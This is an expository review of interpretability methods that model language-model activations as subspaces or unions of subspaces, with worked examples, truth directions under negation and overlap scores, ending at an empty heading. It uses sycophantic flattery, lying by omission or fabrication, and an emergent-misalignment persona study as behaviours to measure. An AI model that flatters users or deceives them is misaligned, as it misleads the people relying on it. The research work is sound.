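# Single subspaces and unions of subspaces as models of neural network activations across mixed behaviours

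## Activations, subspaces and behavioural modes

For every token (a word or a piece of one), each layer of a large language model computes a vector of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Interpretability research studies activations to find out how a network arrives at its behaviour. One of its most common tools is the linear subspace, which is the set of all linear combinations of a few directions. Researchers use it to represent an activation with a few numbers instead of thousands.

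Suppose a researcher runs a chat model on several thousand prompts and records one activation for each. Some prompts ask for something harmful, and the model refuses. In others, the user states a wrong opinion, and the model flatters the user by agreeing. The rest are ordinary questions that get plain answers. The researcher then fits a single ten-dimensional subspace to all the activations. Even if these ten directions account for most of the variation, the coordinates along them may not distinguish a refusal from a flattering reply, and an edit along them that suppresses flattery may also change the refusals. Three smaller subspaces, one per behaviour, might have described the data better.

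### Directions, rank and projection

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, researchers most often study activations from the residual stream. This is a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. Its individual coordinates have no special meaning. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* that if you applied an invertible linear map to the vector and undid it in the weights that follow, the coordinates would change but the model would compute the same outputs. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions anywhere in the space, not only along the coordinate axes.

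All multiples of one direction form a line through the origin, and all combinations of two independent directions form a plane through it. In general, r independent directions span a linear subspace of rank r. Low-rank subspaces are convenient for analysis, and some models also use them internally. *Talking Heads* describes two language models in which some layers write features into low-rank subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them out.

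Orthogonal projection replaces an activation with the nearest point in a subspace. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection of an activation h is UUᵀh, and the remainder h − UUᵀh is perpendicular to the subspace. For example, projecting the point (3, 4) onto the horizontal axis gives (3, 0) and leaves a remainder of (0, 4). The squared length falls from 25 to 9, so the axis captures 36% of it. The usual measure of how well a subspace describes data is this share of squared length, averaged over many vectors. To "project out" a subspace means to keep only the remainder.

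A linear subspace always contains the origin, but activations often cluster far from it. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, therefore normally begins by subtracting the average activation. It then fits an affine subspace, which is a linear subspace shifted by a fixed offset. The component that activations share can be much larger than the differences between them. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, recorded activations from the model Gemma-2 under several personas and in several hundred social situations. The cosine similarity of two activations (1 means the same direction) was near 0.99 for different personas in one situation, and nearly as high for one persona in different situations. To see the effect of a persona at all, they subtracted the activation for a neutral persona in the same situation. Taking differences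 also cancels any shift common to all activations, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*.

### Why a union is not a sum

The sum of two subspaces is the smallest subspace that contains both. For the horizontal and vertical lines through the origin of a plane, the sum is the whole plane, because every point in the plane is the sum of a point on each line. For example, (2, 3) is (2, 0) plus (0, 3). The union of the two lines contains only the points on the lines themselves, so it includes (2, 0) and (0, 3) but not (2, 3). The union is therefore not a linear subspace, since a subspace must contain the sum of any two of its points.

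Adding a third line at 45 degrees changes the union, but the sum is still the same plane. Someone who knows only the sum cannot tell whether the data lay on two lines, on three, or all over the plane.

Modelling activations as a union of subspaces is a different claim from modelling them as the sum of those subspaces, which is a single larger subspace. Suppose refusals lie on one line and flattering replies on another. In the union, every activation belongs to one behaviour or the other, so a label and one number describe it. The sum also includes every blend of the two, so describing an activation takes two numbers. The difference grows with the number and size of the subspaces. Ten five-dimensional subspaces can have a fifty-dimensional sum, while a point in their union still needs only a label and five numbers. The pieces of a union also need not pass through the origin. *From Directions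 to Regions* (2026) models activation space as a collection of local regions, each with its own few directions of variation, rather than as one global space.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The case for using subspaces rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Its best-known early evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors that older language models assigned to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector near "queen". The name became common after Elhage and colleagues used it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted five papers with the phrase up to the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

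Under the most common version of the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a single direction. The strong form applies this to every feature the network uses, and the weak form only to some. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is nearly irrefutable, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as a feature the hypothesis doesn't cover. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) separate the claim that each representation lies along a line from the claim that a model's internal state is a sparse sum of such representations. They dispute the first claim with features that need two dimensions, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, though these still lie in a small linear subspace.

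A more permissive version, the linear subspace hypothesis, holds that one linear subspace contains all the information about a concept such as grammatical number. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) credits this hypothesis to Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016). If it is correct, removing an activation's component in that subspace should erase the concept, and keeping only that component should preserve it.

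The idea that concepts are directions appeals to researchers partly for practical reasons. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) observe in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that, if it is true, linear algebra is enough to interpret and control a model. Elhage and colleagues add reasons to expect linear features. A neuron that compares its input with a template responds more strongly the better the match, so simple computations naturally produce a linear code. Each layer also begins with a linear function, which lets it pick out a linear feature from the previous layer in one step. They also suggest that separate directions may help a network generalise beyond inputs close to its training examples.

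Features that add up linearly are not necessarily easy to read off. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat these as separate hypotheses and work out the vector dimension each requires. Suppose a vector has to store m features, of which at most k are active at once. A non-linear decoder can recover them from a vector whose dimension grows like k log(m/k), while a linear decoder needs a dimension that grows roughly with the square of k.

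Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is testable only for a named model, location in the network, feature and dataset. They describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues, on a network trained on records of the board game Othello, in which the result depended heavily on the choice of feature. Linear classifiers identified the colour of each piece from the network's activations with 62 to 75% accuracy, but the same kind of classifier reached 99% when labelling pieces as "mine" or "yours". For mixed behaviours the dataset matters just as much, since a direction that passes the test on refusals alone may fail it when the data also include flattering replies.

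### Describing, reading out and intervening

Park and colleagues found that researchers use "linear representation" with three meanings, each corresponding to a different use of a subspace. They proved that these meanings coincide under a suitable choice of geometry. But Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only a model's last layer, whereas in experiments the clearest linear structure is mostly in the middle layers. In those layers, evidence that a subspace works for one use does not automatically show that it works for another.

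The most modest use of a fitted subspace is to describe how much of the variation it captures. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) did this for language, giving four open-weight models the same mathematics problems in eleven languages. It built a rank-ten subspace from the average activation for each language and measured how much of the difference between two translations of a problem lay inside it. At the layers where the fit was poorest, the subspace captured between 24.0 and 44.8% of the difference, depending on the model. In two of the four models, ten PCA directions computed without the language labels captured slightly more at those layers. A subspace can therefore describe a kind of variation fairly well without being specific to it.

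To read a property out of activations, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property such as "this reply is a refusal", usually from a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. A probe may depend on a direction with so little variance that a subspace fitted to describe the activations would omit it. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in a Gemma model, the direction that best separated sycophantic replies (those that tell users what they want to hear) from other replies held 0.1% of the total variance, while the largest component of what remained held 46.6%. A subspace that describes a property may also leave some of it out. After Punglia and colleagues projected out their language subspaces, new probes trained on the remainder still identified the language with more than 99.7% accuracy.

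That result is evidence against the idea that language is encoded in one small subspace, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because correlated features can reveal a concept even after its own direction is erased. Guerner and colleagues construct a toy language in which the verb "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, so the identity of the verb still reveals grammatical number after the direction for number is erased. A successful probe also does not show that the model itself uses the information.

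Intervening means editing activations while the model runs, either by adding a vector (steering) or by projecting out a subspace, and observing the output. Only intervention tests whether a subspace affects behaviour, and the result depends heavily on what is measured. When Punglia and colleagues edited the language subspace of Qwen2.5-7B during generation, one setting raised the share of correct answers from 62.80 to 65.75%, but the share of replies in the requested language fell from 99.82 to 80.58%. A narrower, rank-one edit raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the requested language from 62.62 to 64.22%.

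A direction that works in a probe is not necessarily the right one for steering, although both are lists of the same number of entries. Yao and colleagues show that the two behave differently under a change of coordinates. If the first entry of every activation is doubled, a steering vector's first entry must also be doubled to have the same effect, while a probe's first weight must be halved to give the same score.

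### Behavioural modes

A behavioural mode is a distinct behaviour, or a distinct form of one behaviour, that researchers can use to sort data. Refusing, flattering and answering plainly are modes, as are lying by omission and lying by fabrication, which are both forms of deception. Researchers sort the data using prompts, labels or judgements of the replies rather than the activations, so they have to test whether the modes match anything in the network's geometry.

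Jain and colleagues tested this for sycophancy. They wrote system prompts for three kinds of agreeable persona, one that wants harmony, one that seeks approval through flattery and one that fears conflict, and ran these and a neutral persona through 948 situations. A judge model that saw only the replies identified the persona 57.8% of the time, while linear probes on the activations made no errors from layer 14 onward. However, the personas' instructions were in the prompt, and the probes may simply have detected them. In a second experiment without personas, where only the situation pushed the model towards one mode, probes still reached 96.7% accuracy, though differences in the content of the situations could have helped them. The modes shared a dominant sycophancy direction and differed along smaller ones.

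Two modes can also produce the same visible behaviour. A model may agree with a user because the user is right or because the user wants agreement. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) compared the main directions of variation in the two cases and found them largely distinct. One pair was 24 degrees apart, but most of the others were between 65 and 89 degrees apart (90 is perpendicular). However, this separation did not explain why steering affected the two kinds of agreement so differently.

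A behavioural mode is a class of behaviour. Its activations may vary along many directions, and several modes may share a direction, such as the common sycophancy direction. In statistics, by contrast, a "mode of variation" is a direction along which data spread, such as a principal component, and a "mode" can also be a peak of a distribution.

### Mixing across inputs and within one activation

A dataset can mix behavioural modes across inputs or within a single activation. When modes are mixed across inputs, each activation comes from only one mode, as when one prompt leads to a refusal and another to flattery. A union of subspaces is the natural model for this case because no activation needs to combine modes. When modes are mixed within an activation, several are active at once, as when a model refuses a request while praising the person who made it. The natural model is then a sum. If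 w₁ is the direction for refusal and w₂ the direction for flattery, the activation contains x₁w₁ + x₂w₂, with x₁ and x₂ both well above zero. A strict union of the refusal and flattery subspaces does not include such combinations.

The linear representation hypothesis assumes that activations mix many concepts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises it as a hidden state equal to the sum of the vectors for all the concepts present, so topic, language and tone are added together in the same vector. This leaves open how behaviours combine, because a text always has both a topic and a language, but a reply may well be a refusal or an answer but not both. Engels and colleagues make a similar distinction for the parts of a multi-dimensional feature. Breeds of dog form what they call a mixture, in which the parts are never active together, whereas latitude and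 longitude are separable, meaning that they vary independently. Many pairs of behaviours probably fall between these extremes, occurring together sometimes but less often than chance would predict.

How a researcher records activations can also affect which kind of mixing a dataset shows. A reply may open with a compliment and end with a refusal, with each token's activation belonging to one mode. Many studies average the activations over the whole reply to get one vector per example, which blends the two modes.

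## What a single subspace does to a mixture of modes

A researcher can always fit one subspace to activations from several behavioural modes, even if it describes none of them well. The resulting subspace depends on how common each mode is, how widely its activations spread, and how far apart the modes' averages are. The arithmetic is easy to follow in two or three dimensions, and it explains much of what researchers have seen when language models read true and false statements.

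### Three common recipes

PCA on activations starts from one activation per input. The researcher subtracts the mean activation m and forms the covariance matrix C, which is the average of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ over all activations h. For any unit vector u, uᵀCu is the variance of the data along u. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance, and each later component is the direction with the largest variance among those perpendicular to the earlier ones. The mean and the top r components define the r-dimensional affine subspace with the smallest average squared distance to the activations. PCA needs no labels, but it picks up a behaviour only if that behaviour accounts for a large part of the variance.

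Researchers use PCA on paired differences to try to avoid this limitation. They collect pairs of inputs that differ in the behaviour and little else, such as one question followed by a refusal and the same question followed by an answer. Subtracting one activation in each pair from the other cancels most of the effect of topic and wording. The top principal components of these differences span the subspace.

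Subtracting the average difference before running PCA matters a great deal, because centred PCA describes how the differences vary and discards what they have in common. Suppose a behaviour adds the same vector v to every activation, so that every difference equals v. Without centring, the top direction is v, but centring makes every difference zero and leaves the first component undefined, as Im and Li (2025) point out in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*.

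The difference-in-means vector is the average activation with the behaviour minus the average without it. For paired data, it equals the average of the paired differences. Im and Li prove that no other constant vector, added to the activations without the behaviour, brings them closer on average (in squared distance) to their partners. In most of their steering tests, it also did better than either form of PCA. They illustrate why with an example in which activations vary mostly in a direction unrelated to the behaviour, so the first principal component is nearly perpendicular to the direction the researcher wants. But their proof concerns the average over all pairs, and if the pairs come from several modes, that average may not resemble the difference in any one mode.

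### How the pooled variance divides

Suppose mode k supplies a share qₖ of the activations and has mean mₖ and covariance Cₖ. The overall mean m is then the sum of the qₖmₖ. An activation h from mode k differs from m by

h − m = (h − mₖ) + (mₖ − m),

which is its deviation from the mean of its own mode plus that mode's deviation from the overall mean. To get the pooled covariance, multiply this expression by its own transpose and average over all the data. The cross terms vanish because deviations from a mode's own mean average to zero within the mode. This leaves

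C = Σₖ qₖCₖ + Σₖ qₖ(mₖ − m)(mₖ − m)ᵀ.

The first sum is the weighted average of the covariances within the modes, and the second is the covariance of the mode means. With two modes, the second sum simplifies to q₁q₂(m₁ − m₂)(m₁ − m₂)ᵀ. It adds a variance of q₁q₂‖m₁ − m₂‖² along the line through the two means.

PCA on activations depends only on their mean m and covariance C, so two datasets that share both get the same components. For example, if the data are split equally between two perpendicular lines through the origin, with variance 4 along each, the pooled variance is 2 in every direction of their plane. PCA gives the same result for a round cloud in that plane with the same mean and a variance of 2 in every direction.

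### Four small cases

Suppose activations for refusals lie along the first axis of a three-dimensional space and those for flattering replies lie along the second. Both sets have mean zero and variance 4, and 90% of the data are refusals. The pooled variance is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 along the first axis and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 along the second, so the first principal component is the refusal axis and explains 90% of the variance. It explains all of the variance among refusals and none among flattering replies, which all project to the origin, so the 90% is an average weighted by each mode's share of the data.

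If the proportions were reversed, the first component would turn by 90 degrees, even though neither behaviour had changed. A rare mode can also determine the first component if its variance is large enough. If the flattering replies had variance 40, they would contribute 0.1 × 40 = 4, more than the refusals' 3.6.

Now suppose the two modes are equally common and their lines are 60 degrees apart. Each line is 30 degrees from the bisector of the angle between them, so the pooled variance is 4 × cos²30° = 3 along the bisector and 4 × sin²30° = 1 across it. The first component is therefore the bisector, which explains 75% of the variance, both overall and within each mode. Each mode's own line would explain 100% of that mode's variance, but the refusal line would explain only 25% of the variance in flattery, for an average of 62.5% across the two modes. The coordinate along the bisector also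 doesn't show which mode a reply came from. A refusal 2 units along its line and a flattering reply 2 units along the other both get the coordinate 1.73.

How much variance a single line can explain in a mixture of two lines depends on the angle θ between them. If the two lines are equally common and have the same variance, and θ is at most 90 degrees, their bisector explains a share cos²(θ/2) of the total variance. At 20 degrees this is 97%, and few researchers would notice the loss. At 90 degrees the bisector explains only 50%, as does every other direction in the plane.

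In the third case the lines are again perpendicular and equally common, but the means of the modes are 6 apart along the third axis, with refusals at +3 and flattering replies at −3. The average variance within the modes is 2 along each of the first two axes. The gap between the means adds a variance of ¼ × 6² = 9 along the third axis, which is therefore the first component, with 9/13 or 69% of the total variance. An activation's coordinate along it is always +3 or −3, which identifies the mode perfectly but doesn't show where the activation lies on its line. The third axis is the first component whenever the gap between the means exceeds about 2.8, because it then has more variance than either of the other axes. Subtracting each mode's mean would remove the third axis from the result, but a researcher would need to know the modes already.

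Keeping more components solves some of these problems. With two components for the 90-to-10 mixture, the subspace is the plane containing both lines, so both modes fit perfectly. However, the point (2, 2, 0) also fits perfectly, although it lies 2 units from each line. As a model of refusals and flattery, the subspace therefore includes a blend that neither mode ever produces. A model with one line per mode would exclude that point.

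The plane preserves which mode an activation came from. Every refusal has a zero second coordinate and every flattering reply has a zero first coordinate, so comparing the absolute values of the two coordinates identifies the mode of any point except the origin. But a linear probe cannot make this comparison, because it uses only a weighted sum of the coordinates. If the points on each line are spread symmetrically around the origin, that sum is spread symmetrically around zero for both modes, and the AUROC (the chance that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative) is 0.5. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a subspace has lost the information about the mode.

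### Contrasts that cancel

The difference-in-means vector has a problem of its own when the data are mixed. Suppose one set of pairs contrasts honesty with lying by omission and another contrasts honesty with fabrication. Let the average differences be unit vectors a and b, with an angle t between them. If both sets are the same size, the pooled difference in means is (a + b)/2. Its squared length is

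(1 + 1 + 2 cos t)/4 = cos²(t/2),

so its length is cos(t/2). At 60 degrees this is 0.87, at 90 degrees 0.71 and at 120 degrees 0.5. If the two contrasts point in opposite directions, the average is zero, and the researcher could conclude that the behaviour has no direction at all when each form of it has a clear one.

Rescaling the average to its full length doesn't correct its direction, which is still t/2 away from each contrast. Unequal shares make the average longer, which hides the disagreement. If a and b are opposed and 90% of the pairs come from the first set, the average has length 0.8 and points along a, which is the wrong direction for the other 10%. The simplest safeguard is to compute a vector for each mode before pooling. If these vectors are long but their average is short, they disagree. If they are short too, the behaviour barely affects the activations at that layer.

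PCA on uncentred differences ignores the sign of each difference, because d and −d contribute the same matrix ddᵀ. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) proves in general that swapping the labels within any pair leaves the resulting directions unchanged. Opposed contrasts therefore reinforce each other, and the line they share becomes the first direction. But no orientation of that line is right for both modes, because a positive score that means "lie" in one mode means "honest" in the other.

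### True and false statements under negation

Statements with and without the word "not" are the best-studied real case of contrasts that disagree. Several groups had trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and critics found that these probes could fail on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023) investigated this in the LLaMA-2 models in *The Geometry of Truth*. They recorded the activation at the full stop of simple sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and their negations.

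Within a dataset built from one template, the top two principal components separated true statements from false ones. But when Marks and Tegmark recorded activations at the last word instead of the full stop, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word, putting those that ended in "China" together whether they were true or not.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the axes of separation for plain and negated statements were roughly perpendicular at layer 12. They pointed in opposite directions in earlier layers and aligned in later ones.

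Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations contain two features. One is truth, and the other could be something like close association, which links "Paris" and "France" whether or not the sentence contains "not". Close association correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. The probabilities that the largest model assigned to the sentences show a similar reversal. They correlated with truth at 0.85 for the plain city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. Probes trained on both kinds of statement generalised better, as one would expect if close association no longer predicted truth in the mixed training data.

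Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into an equation. In simplified notation, the activation for a statement is approximately

h ≈ μ + τg + τps,

where μ is the average for statements on that topic and of that form, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both forms. The vector s is a polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. Bürger and colleagues estimated g and s by least squares.

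In LLaMA3-8B, scores along g gave an AUROC close to one for both affirmative and negated statements. Scores along s gave an AUROC close to one for affirmative statements but close to zero for negated ones. An AUROC near zero means the direction still separates the statements almost perfectly, but in the wrong order.

The equation puts the two forms on two lines, like the refusals and flattering replies in the small cases. After subtraction of μ, affirmative statements lie at ±(g + s) and negated ones at ±(g − s). How the lines are arranged depends on the lengths of g and s, because

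(g + s) · (g − s) = |g|² − |s|².

The truth contrasts of the two forms point partly in opposite directions if s is longer than g, are perpendicular if g and s are equally long, and point partly the same way if g is longer.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced this balance through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied in their Llama model, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. Probes trained on affirmative statements scored near zero on negated ones in layers 4 to 10 but generalised well in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional truth subspace is a transitional stage in the model's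 processing, not a universal property. Marks and Tegmark saw a matching order in an older model, where the axes were first opposed, then perpendicular, then aligned.

The three recipes give different results on such data. Suppose affirmative and negated pairs are equally common, and we subtract the false statement's activation from the true one's in each pair. The differences are 2(g + s) and 2(g − s). Their mean is 2g, so the difference-in-means vector recovers the general truth direction. Cancellation helps here because it removes the part that differs between the modes. PCA on uncentred differences uses the matrix 4(ggᵀ + ssᵀ) and, if g and s are perpendicular, returns the direction of whichever is longer. Centring the differences subtracts 2g from each, so PCA then returns the direction of s and misses the general truth direction.

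Vicidomini's experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B illustrate the uncentred version. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth contrasts was −0.415, so the lines along them were about 65 degrees apart. As with the two lines 60 degrees apart, the first component should be close to the bisector of the acute angle, which here is the polarity-sensitive direction. When Vicidomini mixed both kinds of pair without marking which were negated, the top direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.157 with the general one. An axis fitted to affirmative statements alone scored an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction scored 0.954. These results match the geometric prediction, though they come from one small model.

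How well the difference in means works depends on the balance between affirmative and negated statements. With 90% affirmative pairs, the average difference is 2(g + 0.8s). If g and s are perpendicular and s is more than about 12% longer than g, this vector ranks false negated statements above true ones. Its overall accuracy may still look good because most of the data are affirmative.

Bürger and colleagues also show that what PCA finds depends heavily on how the data are prepared. They subtracted each dataset's mean and then averaged its true and false statements separately, which removes most of the variation unrelated to truth. Two components then explained more than 60% of the remaining variance, and they matched g and s with cosines of 0.98 and 0.97. In the raw activations, the same two components held only about 10% of the variance, so a researcher judging directions by raw variance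 could easily have missed them.

Conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations did not add a third large component. However, true and false statements about cities were still linearly separable after projecting out the plane, apparently because of features specific to that topic. Bürger and colleagues therefore claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

Other kinds of variety in the data can also make one direction a poor fit. On pairs from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, Vicidomini's single axis reached an AUROC of 0.792 and a full linear probe reached 0.854. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions, the axis fell to 0.638 while the probe reached 0.841. Vicidomini attributes the wider gap to a truth direction that changes with the material, but the comparison does not include TruthfulQA alone, and a single axis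 may fit that dataset poorly even without mixing. The prompt can also change the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put a question such as "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the probe directions were nearly perpendicular to those found without the question.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions emerge only in more capable models, though it did not test whether the models use them. A model can represent truth without using it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model tested, with and without negation, but the answers of several base models did not reflect this distinction. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, corrected the answers.

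### Removing the expression subspace

Bürger and colleagues needed truth labels to separate g from s. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) find the unwanted part without such labels. They have models judge something, such as whether a proposed answer is correct, and vary how the models must express the judgment. The question may be "Is the proposed answer correct?" or "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", and the reply may be a word, a letter or a sentence.

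Jang and colleagues start with a readout w, a difference-in-means vector that separates correct from incorrect answers under the ordinary question. They then run each input under two different instructions and subtract one final-layer activation from the other. Unlike the usual pairs, these keep the thing being judged fixed and change the wording, so the judgment should largely cancel and the effect of the wording should remain. After centring the differences, they take the leading directions as the columns of a matrix E, which spans what they call the expression subspace. They keep as many directions as two halves of the data agree on closely, typically eight. The new readout is (I − EEᵀ)w, the part of w outside the expression subspace.

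Bürger and colleagues' equation suggests why this works, if negating the question acts like negating the statement. The input contributes τ(g + s) under the ordinary question and τ(g − s) under the negated one, so the difference is 2τs. Centring removes any fixed shift caused by the instruction, but not s, because the sign of τ varies from input to input. A readout fitted under the ordinary question points along g + s, so removing s leaves g if the two are perpendicular. Jang and colleagues claim only a separation in the activations, not an account of the model's mechanism.

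They tested the readout on fourteen combinations of model and dataset. The instructions they had used to find the subspace included the ordinary question, but they held out four others, including the negated question about correctness. The original readout's average AUROC was 0.815 under the ordinary question and 0.650 under the negated one. After they removed the expression subspace, it scored 0.802 under the negated question, close to the 0.805 of a readout fitted directly on negated questions. The gains under negation were larger on two other tasks. AUROC rose from 0.504 to 0.827 for judging whether one statement follows from another, and from 0.480 to 0.891 for judging whether a reply is safe.

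The average of 0.650 combines very different cases. Under the negated question, the original readout scored 0.944 for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of school mathematics problems, where negation hardly mattered, but 0.174 for Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions, a clear reversal. The corrected readout scored 0.965 in the first case and 0.829 in the second.

About half of the original readout's squared length lay in the expression subspace, but removing that subspace did not harm the readout under the ordinary question, where the AUROC was 0.818 afterwards. Removing a random subspace of the same rank had no effect. Jang and colleagues also removed a subspace of that rank spanned by the leading principal components of the activations. It contained about 99% of the readout's squared length, and PCA did not separate the judgment from the wording, so removing it took away both. This lowered the median AUROC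 under negation by 0.087, whereas removing the expression subspace raised it by 0.093.

A simpler method did almost as well. Jang and colleagues fitted the readout to labelled data from two formats, one in which A meant "correct" and one in which B did, and it reached 0.794 under the negated question. Pooling the formats presumably cancelled much of what depended on the wording. The expression subspace has the advantage of needing no labels from a second format, although the original readout still needs labels from the first.

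In Jang and colleagues' experiments, the problem appears late in the network. Their readout scored 0.786 under the ordinary question and 0.783 under the negated one halfway through the network, but 0.813 and 0.632 nine tenths of the way through. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, the two forms disagreed early and agreed from the middle layers on. The likely reason for the difference is that "not" in a statement changes whether the statement is true, while "incorrect" in the question changes which word the model has to say. A truth direction can therefore reverse in early or late layers, depending on which part of the prompt contains the negation.

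### Three meanings of blurring

When researchers say that a single subspace "blurs" several modes, they may mean three different faults, each with its own test and remedy.

One problem is loss by truncation, where the subspace has too few directions and leaves out variation that some mode needs, as when one component described the refusals but none of the flattery. The overall share of explained variance can hide this loss, so the researcher has to compute the share separately for each mode. Keeping more components fixes the problem, and giving each mode equal weight in the fit can too.

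A single subspace can also obscure which activations belong to which mode, or to any mode at all. Activations from different modes may get the same coordinates, or the subspace may contain blends that no mode produces. Adding components can separate activations that share coordinates, but excluding the blends requires a different kind of model, such as a union of subspaces. A researcher can test for shared coordinates by trying to predict the mode from them with both linear and non-linear classifiers.

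The third is a compromised direction, where a single vector is used for several contrasts and matches none of them, or even reverses one. This can happen even when the subspace has lost nothing, because the error comes from choosing one vector within it. The test is to score each mode separately and look for an AUROC well below 0.5. A pooled score can hide a reversal, because a direction that works perfectly on half of the data and backwards on the other half may score no better than chance overall.

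Separate modes do not always need separate readouts. For example, in Bürger and colleagues' equation, affirmative and negated statements lie on different lines. A union of two lines therefore describes them more tightly than the plane does, but the single direction g is enough to read truth correctly from both.

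## Measuring how far modes share a subspace

Whether several modes need several subspaces depends on how the modes' subspaces lie relative to one another. One angle describes this for two lines through the origin. Larger subspaces need more than one angle, because two planes can share one direction and still differ in the other.

### Principal angles and the overlap score

The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair. Repeating this gives k principal angles for two k-dimensional subspaces.

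In practice nobody has to search for these vectors. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the entries of UᵀV are the cosines between each column of U and each column of V. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a particular set of perpendicular directions, and the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles. The overlap score is the average of their squares:

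overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ)/k.

The overlap score is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. It equals the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV, divided by k. It is also the average squared length that remains when you project unit vectors, drawn uniformly from one subspace, onto the other.

For example, suppose one plane in three-dimensional space is spanned by the first two axes, and another by the first axis and the vector (0, 0.5, 0.87). The rows of UᵀV are (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), so the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees and the overlap is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. The overlap does not depend on which orthonormal basis we choose for each plane. If we describe the second plane by the sum and difference of its two vectors, rescaled to unit length, the entries of UᵀV become 0.71, 0.71, 0.35 and −0.35, but their squares still add to 1.25.

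Two pairs of subspaces can have the same average overlap but overlap in different ways. Two planes score 0.5 if they share one direction and are perpendicular in the other, or if both principal angles are 45 degrees. In the first case, each mode's plane contains a direction that a researcher could remove without affecting the other plane, but in the second case there is no such direction.

Researchers also use different versions of the score, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, add the squared cosines without dividing by k. If both subspaces are spanned by vectors from the same perpendicular set, this sum is the number of those vectors they share. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages the cosines without squaring them, which would give the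 two planes above a score of 0.75 instead of 0.625.

### What counts as a high score

Small random subspaces of a large space are almost perpendicular. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures, on average, k/d of a unit vector's squared length, so the expected overlap of two such subspaces is k/d, as *Keep It CALM* (2026) notes. For two planes in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for the residual stream, this is 2/4096, or about 0.0005. The average cosine for the same planes is about 0.02, forty times as large, so a chance level applies only to the version of the score it was calculated for. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found an average angle of about 88.7 degrees between random low-rank subspaces in roughly 4,000 dimensions.

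Two subspaces fitted to the same model's activations are likely to overlap more than this chance level even if they describe unrelated things, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. A stricter baseline uses subspaces that reflect this uneven variance. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) tests whether a model encodes its answers in two languages within one eight-dimensional subspace. It compares the overlap with that of random subspaces and with that of subspaces from independently trained models.

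*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows that an overlap many times the chance level can be misleading. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical responses twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. He took the top four directions of the activation differences in each of four unrelated domains. The resulting persona subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513 across domains, 657 times the chance level of 4/5120. But subspaces for a contrast in style overlapped even more, at 0.801. Nadaf points out that a formal tone looks much the same in medicine as in code, so a high overlap is unsurprising for style.

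He then combined the domains into one eight-dimensional persona core and one style core. The overlap between the two cores was 0.182, more than a hundred times chance, but about 82% of the persona core lay outside the style core. We could therefore call the cores "shared" compared with chance or "distinct" compared with complete overlap.

In practice, even two subspaces estimated from different samples of the same mode would have an overlap below 1, because researchers estimate them from limited data. The overlap between two modes is therefore also hard to interpret without knowing how much separate estimates of each mode's own subspace overlap.

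### Categories of refusal and sycophancy

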